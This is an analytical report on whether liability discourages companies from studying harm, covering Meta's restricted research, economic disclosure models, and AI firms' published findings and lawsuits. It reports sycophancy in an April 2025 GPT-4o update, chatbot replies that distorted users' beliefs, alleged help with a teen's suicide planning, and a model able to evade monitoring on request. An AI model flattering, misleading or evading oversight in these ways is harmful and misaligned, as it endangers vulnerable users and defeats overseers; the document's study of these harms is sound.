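Also in October, another New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*. This case was separate from the March verdict on child safety. The award is larger than the whole multistate settlement, but judges sometimes cut such awards drastically, as one did in *Bullock v. Philip Morris*.

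The Tucson Unified School District in Arizona is the plaintiff in the next federal school district trial, scheduled for January 2027. A trial would let lawyers put Meta's research before another jury, but the public may have to wait for the next case to see it if Tucson settles first.

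## Does punishing companies for what they knew make them stop looking?

Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected people, and in March 2026 two juries saw some of what it had learned. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in studying AI's effects on users. They must now consider whether to keep funding that work or suppress it.

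If a company's research finds that its product causes harm, plaintiffs can use that research as evidence against it. They have less to show a jury if the company never looked, so courts that punish companies for what they knew may discourage them from looking. This argument favors companies because it is a reason to treat them more leniently, but it could still be right.

Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, testified in both of the March trials. He said that Meta's internal research findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public. He also called Meta a "black box" and said, "You don't know what's happening inside of it," according to *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative* (Dinzeo, 2026). His testimony helps explain why a company might fear its own research, but it doesn't show whether Meta did less research as a result,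 a question on which the researchers are the best witnesses.

### Restrictions on research after 2021

Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that Meta tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen's leak in the autumn of 2021. He said the company told researchers how to write reports to limit its risk, and locked down the internal groups where teams had shared data. Anyone working on a sensitive subject, such as child safety, needed a company lawyer to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. Sattizahn alleged that Meta also restricted topics, questions and methods, halted some studies midway, softened or erased findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed.

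One of his allegations fits the argument unusually well. He said Meta required outside contractors to hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them. That arrangement wouldn't save money or protect users, so its only obvious purpose would be to have the contractors know about the reports instead of Meta.

Executives can also avoid learning what their staff know. The day before Meta settled with the states in August 2026, Instagram's top executive faced questions in court about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*.

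### The virtual reality studies

In early 2022 Sattizahn moved to Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual reality headsets. In his first studies there, 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances, meaning that another user's avatar touched or cornered theirs. Among women, 47% said the harm had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of men.

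After these results, Sattizahn said, Meta removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to have. It also told him to describe the problems as industry-wide, although his data concerned Meta's own product. In Germany, his team found that children under the minimum age were facing demands for sex acts and nude photographs. He said Meta demanded that he erase the evidence.

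Cayce Savage worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023 and led its research on young people's safety in virtual reality. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she said she was the first researcher to work full time on whether Meta's headset software was safe for children, and for a while the only one. She started that job in 2022, eight years after Meta bought the headset maker Oculus. A company lawyer reviewed all her work, and Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. She couldn't tell senators what percentage of children were harmed because Meta had not let her do the research.

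Savage said the scrutiny grew so much stricter that she doubted Meta would have let her publish her reports from the first half of 2022 just a year later. She was doing the same job on the same product, so a change in her own interests or methods is an unlikely explanation.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. According to Fox News, a spokesperson said there had never been a blanket ban on research with young people, and that Meta had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies since the start of 2022 on subjects including youth safety and well-being. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, told *The Washington Post* that the allegations were a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. Savage (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that Meta was not being truthful.

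Meta's count and the researchers' account could both be accurate, because a survey would still count as one of the 180 if Meta had cut its questions about emotional harm. To judge whether Meta had stopped looking, an outsider would need to know how many proposals the company refused and what it cut from the ones it approved. But 180 studies is a lot, so Meta probably restricted particular questions rather than research as a whole.

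### Children under 13

The clearest incentive not to know concerns children under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts what companies may collect from them, but it applies to a general-audience service only when the company actually knows that a user is under 13. Savage said that if Meta acknowledged these children, it would have to remove them. In 2023, she said, Meta claimed to have no record of the many underage children using its headsets, because it had deliberately avoided gathering the data and had refused research that would have supplied it.

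Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director, similarly said at the trial in Oakland that Instagram's attitude to users under 13 was "Don't ask, don't tell" (Fortune, 2026). Meta rejected the claims and said the evidence at trial would show its commitment to safety.

If Savage and Béjar are right, Meta acted as you would expect under a law that applies only to companies that know they have child users. But the law may not have been the main reason. Savage also said that removing children would have reduced the number of active users Meta reported to shareholders, so the company could have wanted to keep them even without any legal risk.

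### What Meta's lawyers told researchers

The best evidence that lawsuits affected Meta's research comes from the four documents that Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court described in her October 2025 ruling in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, so the earliest came about a month after the consolidated federal litigation began. In all four, Meta researchers told each other what the company's lawyers had said. The advice included the words "remove", "block", "limit" and "update".

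The document about blocking or redesigning research on teenagers' mental health matters most here because it gives the risk of litigation against Meta as a reason. Sattizahn and Savage inferred the company's motives from how it treated them, but the researchers in this document were reporting the advice at the time, with no audience in mind. They could still have misunderstood the advice, and Williams's ruling was only a finding of probable cause, though she noted that Meta did not challenge the truth of the messages.

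Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). The District's appeal court then left her orders in place, but this was a weak endorsement because the court said it would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, as MLex reported.

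The two California courts that refused to apply the crime-fraud exception did not find that lawyers had stayed out of the research. The state court ruled that plaintiffs may still comment at trial on the direction of Meta's research and on the fact that it stayed unpublished. Jurors could therefore learn that Meta never ran a particular study, but not the reason.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that this kind of advice is routine. Lawyers review drafts because an employee's loose wording can look like the company's conclusion, and an employee who writes "this is negligence" can do great damage even without knowing any law. They have a point, since a careful lawyer would have made Instagram's misleading slide about "1 in 3 teen girls" more accurate. But blocking a study can't make research more accurate.

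Judges have been less willing to let Meta keep former researchers quiet. In December 2025 the company tried to stop one it called "disgruntled" from revealing privileged information in a deposition. Eslinger (2025) reported in *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses* that the judge overseeing discovery rejected the request. Yuan (2025) reported in *US judge reluctant to issue protective order against Meta whistleblower* only that the judge had indicated he was unlikely to grant it.

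A similar dispute arose at the Oakland trial in August 2026, when the states planned to call Sattizahn to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude his testimony in advance and said she would consider each conversation separately. "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk," she said, according to the Daily Journal. Whether to run a survey is often a business decision, so if other judges take the same view, a company that cancels a study on a lawyer's suggestion may have to explain why to a jury. Avoiding research would then become less attractive.

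### What else could explain the restrictions

Meta had reasons unrelated to lawsuits for cutting research. It announced about 11,000 job losses on 9 November 2022, three days before the date on the earliest of the four documents. By the spring of 2026 it had laid off hundreds more people and appeared to be retreating from virtual reality, according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026). Such a retreat would naturally mean less research on virtual reality.

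Cost-cutting could explain why a team shrank or a project ended, but it doesn't explain why Meta would delete the questions about anxiety from a survey that was going ahead anyway, since that saves almost nothing. It also doesn't explain why a lawyer would need to approve every report.

The fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from the fear of bad publicity. Haugen's leak led to hostile news coverage and congressional hearings as well as lawsuits, and the Meta analyst who testified in Tennessee said he worried about people misrepresenting the research. If Meta mainly feared bad publicity, gentler liability rules would not bring the research back.

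Some of the reluctance came before the lawsuits and the leak, so they can't have caused it, though they may have made it worse. Béjar testified that when he returned to Instagram in 2019, a researcher told him that the company had studied addiction but that "you couldn't talk about it", according to California Insider. Anyone who tried to work on the subject attracted unwanted attention from leadership.

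Meta kept doing some difficult research after 2021. Its study of American teenagers over a school year began in 2023, when restrictions on such research were supposedly tightening. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, that a company afraid of punishment stops studying harm altogether.

The researchers who spoke out may not be typical either, because a researcher who got on well with the lawyers would have had no reason to speak out. Still, five other current and former employees took part in Sattizahn's disclosure, so it is hard to dismiss as one man's grievance.

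Nobody can yet say how the 2026 verdicts affected research, because restrictions on research at Meta began years before any jury punished the company. The evidence suggests that Meta steered its researchers away from certain questions when it expected trouble, and that legal risk was one of its reasons. A better test would compare, by subject, the studies researchers proposed with those the company approved each year from 2019 to 2026. Meta presumably has most of the records needed.

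### Why forced disclosure can discourage research

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model a version of this problem. They imagine many companies that each sell a different product. No company knows how much harm its product does, but each can pay to find out. Customers know how much harm products do on average, and they buy less of a product if they think it is dangerous.

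Suppose first that the law forces companies to publish whatever they find. If π(h) is a company's profit when customers expect harm h, and E is an average over all possible levels of harm, a study is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), the average profit when customers know the true risk minus the profit when they assume an average one. This is positive because a company that knows its risk can set a better price, though it must accept bad results along with good ones.

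If companies may keep results private, they publish good ones and hide bad ones, so a bad result costs them only what they spent on the study. Customers become a little suspicious of any company that publishes nothing, so having no good result to show hurts a company more. Both effects make a study worth more to a company, so more companies will pay for one.

In the model, a company with bad news can stay silent because some silent companies haven't done a study, and customers can't tell which ones. If customers knew that every company had done a study, they would assume the worst about any that stayed silent, which would force every company with a tolerable result to publish it.

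Voluntary disclosure therefore produces more research, while mandatory disclosure makes better use of the research that exists. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple way to tell which one is better in a given market. Their result is a reason for caution about disclosure rules but falls well short of a case against them.

An earlier article, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to disclosure. It concluded that sellers should have to reveal what they know, and that the freedom to stay silent can give them too much incentive to investigate. Shavell thought buyers might need that freedom, since an oil company, for example, would have little reason to survey land it hoped to buy if it had to tell the owner what was underneath. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds, however,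 that sellers often know something about what they are selling before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure can then be the more efficient rule for them too. Meta's position is probably closer to this, since its staff had suspicions before they ran their surveys.

The later model differs partly because a company gets only some of the benefit of its research. With a straight-line demand curve and mandatory disclosure, a study is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society. Companies will then do too little research, and letting them hide bad results is a crude way of encouraging them to do more.

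The effect also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure then makes no difference, because customers expect compensation and the company has its own reason to learn the risk. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, and mandatory disclosure again discourages it from looking for risks. But the model covers carelessness in making the product, not failure to warn about it, so it applies to the cases against Meta only by analogy.

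### A worked example

Invented numbers make the effect of punishing knowledge easier to see. Suppose a study costs $1 million and there is a 30% chance that the product is harmful. Finding no harm is worth $4 million to the company, perhaps because it reassures customers. If the study finds harm, the company can fix the product for $8 million or leave it alone and pay $20 million in damages, so it will choose the fix.

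In the first case, the law punishes only known harm. If the company runs the study, it has a 70% chance of gaining $4 million, worth $2.8 million on average, and a 30% chance of spending $8 million, which costs $2.4 million on average. The study itself costs $1 million, so the company loses $0.6 million on average. It loses nothing if it skips the study, so it does better by staying ignorant.

This is bad for everyone else. If the $20 million roughly equals customers' losses from the harm, the company's ignorance costs them $6 million on average, while the study and the repair together would cost only $3.4 million.

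Under a duty to test, the company pays the $20 million for a harmful product whether or not it studied the product. Skipping the study now costs it $6 million on average, while doing the study still costs $0.6 million, so the company does the study.

These results assume that the study always gets the right answer, the repair removes all liability, the company cares only about its average gain or loss, and the harm always comes to light. The last assumption is generous, but under a duty to test, studying would still be cheaper even if harm sometimes stayed hidden, as long as an ignorant company expected to pay for a harmful product more than one time in ten.

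The result under the first rule, which punishes only known harm, depends more on the assumed amounts. If a clean result were worth $5 million instead of $4 million, the study would pay for itself even under that rule. A company that sells to worried parents or hospitals might well value a clean result that highly. But past customers could use the study to sue even after the company had fixed the product. Each extra $1 million the company expected to pay them after finding harm would reduce the study's value by $0.3 million. This is one reason some people propose legal shields for findings that a company reports.

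The chance of keeping a bad result secret also affects whether the company runs the study. Suppose the law punishes only known harm, and the company thinks there is just a 20% chance that a bad result would get out. It would hide the result, because the expected penalty is $4 million (20% of $20 million), half the price of the repair. The study is then worth $0.6 million to the company, so the company runs it, but customers learn nothing from it. If the chance of exposure rises above 30%, the company stops doing the study.

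This may be roughly what happened at Meta. Before 2021 its researchers could study sensitive subjects fairly freely, perhaps because nobody expected their slides to become public. A large leak would have made the company think exposure was more likely, and some studies would no longer have seemed worth the risk. If so, leaks and legal discovery do discourage research, but some of what they discourage is research a company would have kept to itself.

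A company with a duty to test may run a study and still not warn anyone about the harm it finds. In the same example, with a 20% chance of exposure for everyone, the duty makes a study even more attractive compared with ignorance, but a company that finds harm will still hide it instead of paying for the repair.

### Do courts punish ignorance?

American courts apply something between the two rules in the example. Ignorance is not a complete defence to a failure-to-warn claim. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer has a duty to keep up with the science and test its product. But many courts won't let a plaintiff sue over missing tests alone. They treat the lack of testing as part of a claim that the design was defective or the warning inadequate.

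Ignorance still helps a company in practice, because a plaintiff then has to prove what a reasonable study would have found. The outside experiments on social media would make that hard to prove. Punitive damages and deception claims also depend largely on what a company actually knew.

Large penalties take years to arrive, as Olson (2026) points out in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, and this delay weakens the duty further. Many details of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which led to the $25 billion award against Meta in October 2026, had surfaced nearly ten years earlier. A manager deciding whether to pay for a study this year may not expect to still be at the company when a court asks why nobody did one.

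Regulators can impose a clearer duty by listing the tests a company must run. Drug makers have to run required tests before they can sell a new medicine, so avoiding the tests would keep the medicine off the market. But the regulator has to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of gaps in American safety rules. Bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

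## What have AI companies found out about harm to users, and what have they published?

AI developers have voluntarily published some findings of the kind that Meta kept to itself. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning each week. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a study of conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Outsiders can examine the methods behind these findings, which they usually can't do with a leaked slide. But the companies have often left out the numbers readers would most want.

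### The OpenAI and MIT experiment

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined log analysis, a survey and an experiment to find out whether talking to ChatGPT makes people lonelier or emotionally dependent. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI and seven at MIT's Media Lab.

For the log analysis, software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot, and no person read the conversations. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most of these users rarely or never showed most of the signs, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. As with the deactivation experiments, an average across users could hide the people most likely to be in trouble.

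The experiment lasted 28 days. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text only, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a topic condition (personal topics, practical topics or no set topic), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, so the results could be misleading if the chatbot affected those who dropped out differently.

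By the end, participants were less lonely on average but socialised less with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. The people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the rest. But they chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

The comparison between voice and text is stronger, because the researchers assigned participants to one or the other at random. After they adjusted for time spent, people with either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people who had only text. But an engaging voice might do harm by getting people to talk for longer, and the adjustment removes that effect. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the largest group was the one with the engaging voice and no set topic.

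The researchers registered their questions in advance and published the unwelcome result about heavy users. As far as anyone outside the company knows, Meta did neither with Project Mercury. A follow-up that included a group that didn't use ChatGPT would be much more informative about harm.

### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the company's best-known figures. The company estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the percentages can't be added.

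ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. The same calculation for psychosis and mania gives 560,000.

OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million includes only people who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it should leave out those who only hint that they want to die. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but that estimate includes implicit signs, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

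The share of users flagged also depends on how often the software makes mistakes. OpenAI warned that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it did not publish the false-alarm rate or the share of real cases the software catches. If p is the true share of users at risk, s is the share of them the software catches, and f is the share of everyone else it flags by mistake, then the share of all users it flags is s × p + f × (1 − p).

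The same published percentage could be far too high or far too low, depending on the software's error rates, as two invented examples show. If the software catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.07% of other users, it flags 0.15% of users in total when the true share is about 0.10%, or 800,000 people. Nearly half of those flags are false alarms. If it catches only 50% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.025% of other users, it flags the same 0.15% when the true share is about 0.25%, or 2 million people. OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors, but it didn't say so.

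A single estimate can't show whether the problem is growing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million by February 2026. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, at least 1.35 million people would be affected, but the share may have risen or fallen. OpenAI also warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with its earlier ones. If different people are in crisis each week, the total over a year would be far higher than 1.2 million.

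The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some may find it helpful to talk to one. OpenAI does control how ChatGPT replies, and it estimated that an update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about self-harm and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance.

It left out the starting rates. A 65% cut could mean that bad replies fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each received one relevant reply in a week, 42,000 of those replies would be bad in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

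OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies from its new and older models. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model. This is better evidence than a score from OpenAI's own software, although the company recruited the clinicians. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as an undesirable reply is evidently partly a matter of opinion.

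### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users against their interests. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

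OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. On 2 May 2025, the company published a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which describes both the technical mistake and the decision to launch.

OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some answers more than others. For this update, it added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so OpenAI thinks the new reward, together with other changes, weakened an existing reward that had limited sycophancy.

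Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the user trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call". None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

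OpenAI would have struggled to keep the flattery secret, because anyone using ChatGPT could have noticed it. But outsiders couldn't have known about the testers' doubts, which would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. That makes this disclosure more impressive than most. OpenAI explained how the mistake happened, but it didn't report any study of what happened to users who talked to the sycophantic model, so readers learned very little about the harm it did.

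### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic researchers have studied this kind of harm in real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. McCain also led a 2025 study of people who turn to AI for companionship and emotional support.

In the new study, the researchers looked for conversations that could "disempower" users, meaning give them false beliefs, replace their values or get them to act against those values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is spying on him, call someone's husband a narcissist or write all of a user's messages to a romantic interest. The software rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

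The most common severe risk was that users would form false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Risks of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

These figures measure risk, so a conversation counts even if the user ignores Claude's advice. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to regret. Some had sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said "it wasn't me".

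Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of harm are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. That is plausible, but false alarms could also make the estimates too high. The rating software was itself a Claude model, and in a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a lenient test, since software that rated every moderate conversation as severe could still pass it. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

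The researchers also measured change over time, which OpenAI's estimates don't show. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough for this, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the increase was too gradual for the release alone to explain it. The increase also didn't come only from people asking about more personal subjects, because the rate rose within the riskiest subjects too. The mix of users who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

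Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Thumbs-up ratings also helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, so both companies have published evidence that users' approval is a poor guide to their welfare. A developer that trains a model to please people in the short term should expect some of this harm.

Rates at other companies could be very different, because their models behave differently and attract different users. For example, Character.AI's service is built around companions, so an unusually large share of its users may be emotionally attached to a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's figures would be a poor guide to Character.AI's risks.

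### What system cards leave out

System cards appear much more often than studies of users, and both companies now use them to report tests on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic sends its models messages that clearly suggest a crisis, harmless messages about subjects such as suicide prevention, and ambiguous messages, then rates the replies. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It said it had largely dealt with these and some child safety problems by changing the instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's website. Other companies that build apps on these models write their own instructions, so the change might not protect their users.

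Scores from different system cards are hard to compare. In an October document from OpenAI, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored about 51% on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, reports about 69% for what seems to be the same version. The score presumably rose because the test had changed. OpenAI also builds its tests around conversations that earlier models handled badly. This makes a new model look better than its predecessors, since its own worst failures may be in different conversations.

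OpenAI runs live tests too, in which some users get a new model before everyone else. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both the prepared conversations and the live test suggested that emotional reliance had got worse since October, though the live result was uncertain. OpenAI explained that the results have wide margins of error because bad replies are rare and the live tests are small. It reported only the direction of each change and how confident it was, so readers still don't know how often ChatGPT gives a bad reply.

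OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update to ChatGPT, describes a test in which software plays a distressed user and adapts to the model's replies. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% for the previous version to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, OpenAI relied instead on live experiments, in which it said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference between the simulated and live results.

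After the sycophancy failure, OpenAI had promised to block launches over worrying signs "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (A/B tests are these live comparisons). The August release is hard to reconcile with that promise. OpenAI could reasonably answer that real conversations matter more than deliberately difficult simulations, and that the new model still did better than the May version. But the live test isn't very reassuring, because it was too small to detect a modest increase in rare replies and OpenAI hasn't published the rates.

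The August card was also the first to include separate tests for users under 18. On eating disorders, 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, compared with 64% of the previous version's. OpenAI said none of the differences in these tests was statistically significant. The eating disorder test probably contained few conversations, because a gain of 17 percentage points would be significant in a large sample.

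Outsiders have been more critical of the protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. A few days later, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered the failed alerts and OpenAI's first report about teenagers' use of ChatGPT. A model can improve on OpenAI's own tests and still be unsafe by an outsider's standards, or be part of a product whose alerts don't work.

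### User harm compared with catastrophic risk

OpenAI has published much more about whether its models could help hackers or escape human control than about whether they harm users. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about safety. Six deal with hacking, other misuse and models that act outside their instructions, while the seventh covers risky conversations and includes a sentence on users under 18.

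The disclosures about control are also more specific. OpenAI reported that it ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many serious warning signs as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It admitted that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring when testers told it to. A comparable disclosure about users might state how many conversations about suicide OpenAI checked and in what share of them ChatGPT replied dangerously.

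In one system card, Anthropic gives tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating about five pages, nearly as many as its tests of hacking ability. But these tests examine only what the model writes. That is enough to show whether a model can find a security flaw, while a study of loneliness has to follow people for weeks and handle their private information. This difficulty explains some of the gap between research on harm to users and research on hacking.

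OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets danger levels for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself, and it requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Users' mental health isn't one of these categories. OpenAI has to decide publicly whether Astra is a "Critical" hacking risk, but it can release a model that does worse on self-harm without saying how much worse would be unacceptable.

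### Findings that OpenAI allegedly held back

The clearest public allegation that an AI company suppressed research is about jobs, not harm to users. In December 2025 WIRED, citing four sources, reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. At least two employees had reportedly quit over it, including Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

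OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Both accounts could be true if the wider scope included more work meant to persuade policymakers. The complaint is worth taking seriously partly because the team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane specializes in damage control, so he has an interest in how the findings look.

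OpenAI's economists have since published research on job losses. According to Morningstar, they estimated in April 2026 that 18% of American jobs were at relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term, but thought that even among these jobs, reorganisation or growth was more likely than outright losses. The study shows that OpenAI hasn't banned the subject. It doesn't show whether the company holds back more pessimistic results, since an honest team and a selective one could both have published it.

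Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a milder complaint when he left in 2024. He said so many people reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. Much of that review may have been ordinary corporate caution, but it could still keep an awkward finding from the public.

A company can also miss harm without suppressing any findings if too few people are looking for it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that couldn't keep up with the disturbing conversations it had to review.

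### How usable are the disclosures?

AI developers do best on how quickly they publish. OpenAI explained the sycophancy failure a week after it finished releasing the update, and Anthropic's researchers published within about six weeks of the last conversation in their main sample. By comparison, Project Mercury's results took five years to come out. System cards are also quick, but they usually come out on launch day, after the company has already decided to launch.

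The two research papers contain most of the method, including the instructions given to the software that classified conversations. OpenAI's October estimates are much less complete because they lack error rates and starting rates. The sycophancy account describes the test results in words, without the scores that led OpenAI to launch. The system cards contain plenty of scores but no rates from live use.

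Outsiders can't fully check any of these disclosures against the underlying data. They can run the published classification instructions on other conversations, but that would only show whether the software makes obvious mistakes, not whether the 0.076% figure for Claude is correct. OpenAI could have published its false-alarm rate and the share of replies that broke its rules without compromising users' privacy.

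The public knows about these studies because the companies announced them. Outsiders can't tell how many others the companies ran, or whether the unpublished ones were more worrying. Some government lawyers may find out before the public does. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an investigation into user safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

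## What do tobacco and social media predict for AI companies, and is it happening?

The histories of tobacco and social media suggest five predictions about AI companies. The companies will detect harm to users before outsiders do. They will publish their findings selectively. Their research will shrink, or come under lawyers' control, once opponents use it in court. The fullest record will emerge late, through leaks and legal discovery, and settlements will keep most of it from the public.

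The evidence for selective publication is already fairly good. The predictions about courts are harder to test, because the main lawsuits against chatbot developers are still at an early stage.

### The lawsuits so far

In October 2024, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project sued Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. In a motion attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they call the case the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. By November 2025, they had six cases pending against Character.AI.

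Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. They also allege that OpenAI could have cut such conversations off, as it did when users asked for copyrighted material. OpenAI published a blog post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve. It wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In its court answer that November, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

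On 6 November 2025 the two firms filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concern suicides, including that of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The other three plaintiffs survived what they describe as delusions that ChatGPT encouraged. All seven suits concern GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI made more sycophantic in April 2025, and allege that OpenAI designed it to make people dependent and failed to warn them. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) points out that the lawyers' summary is useful but one-sided.

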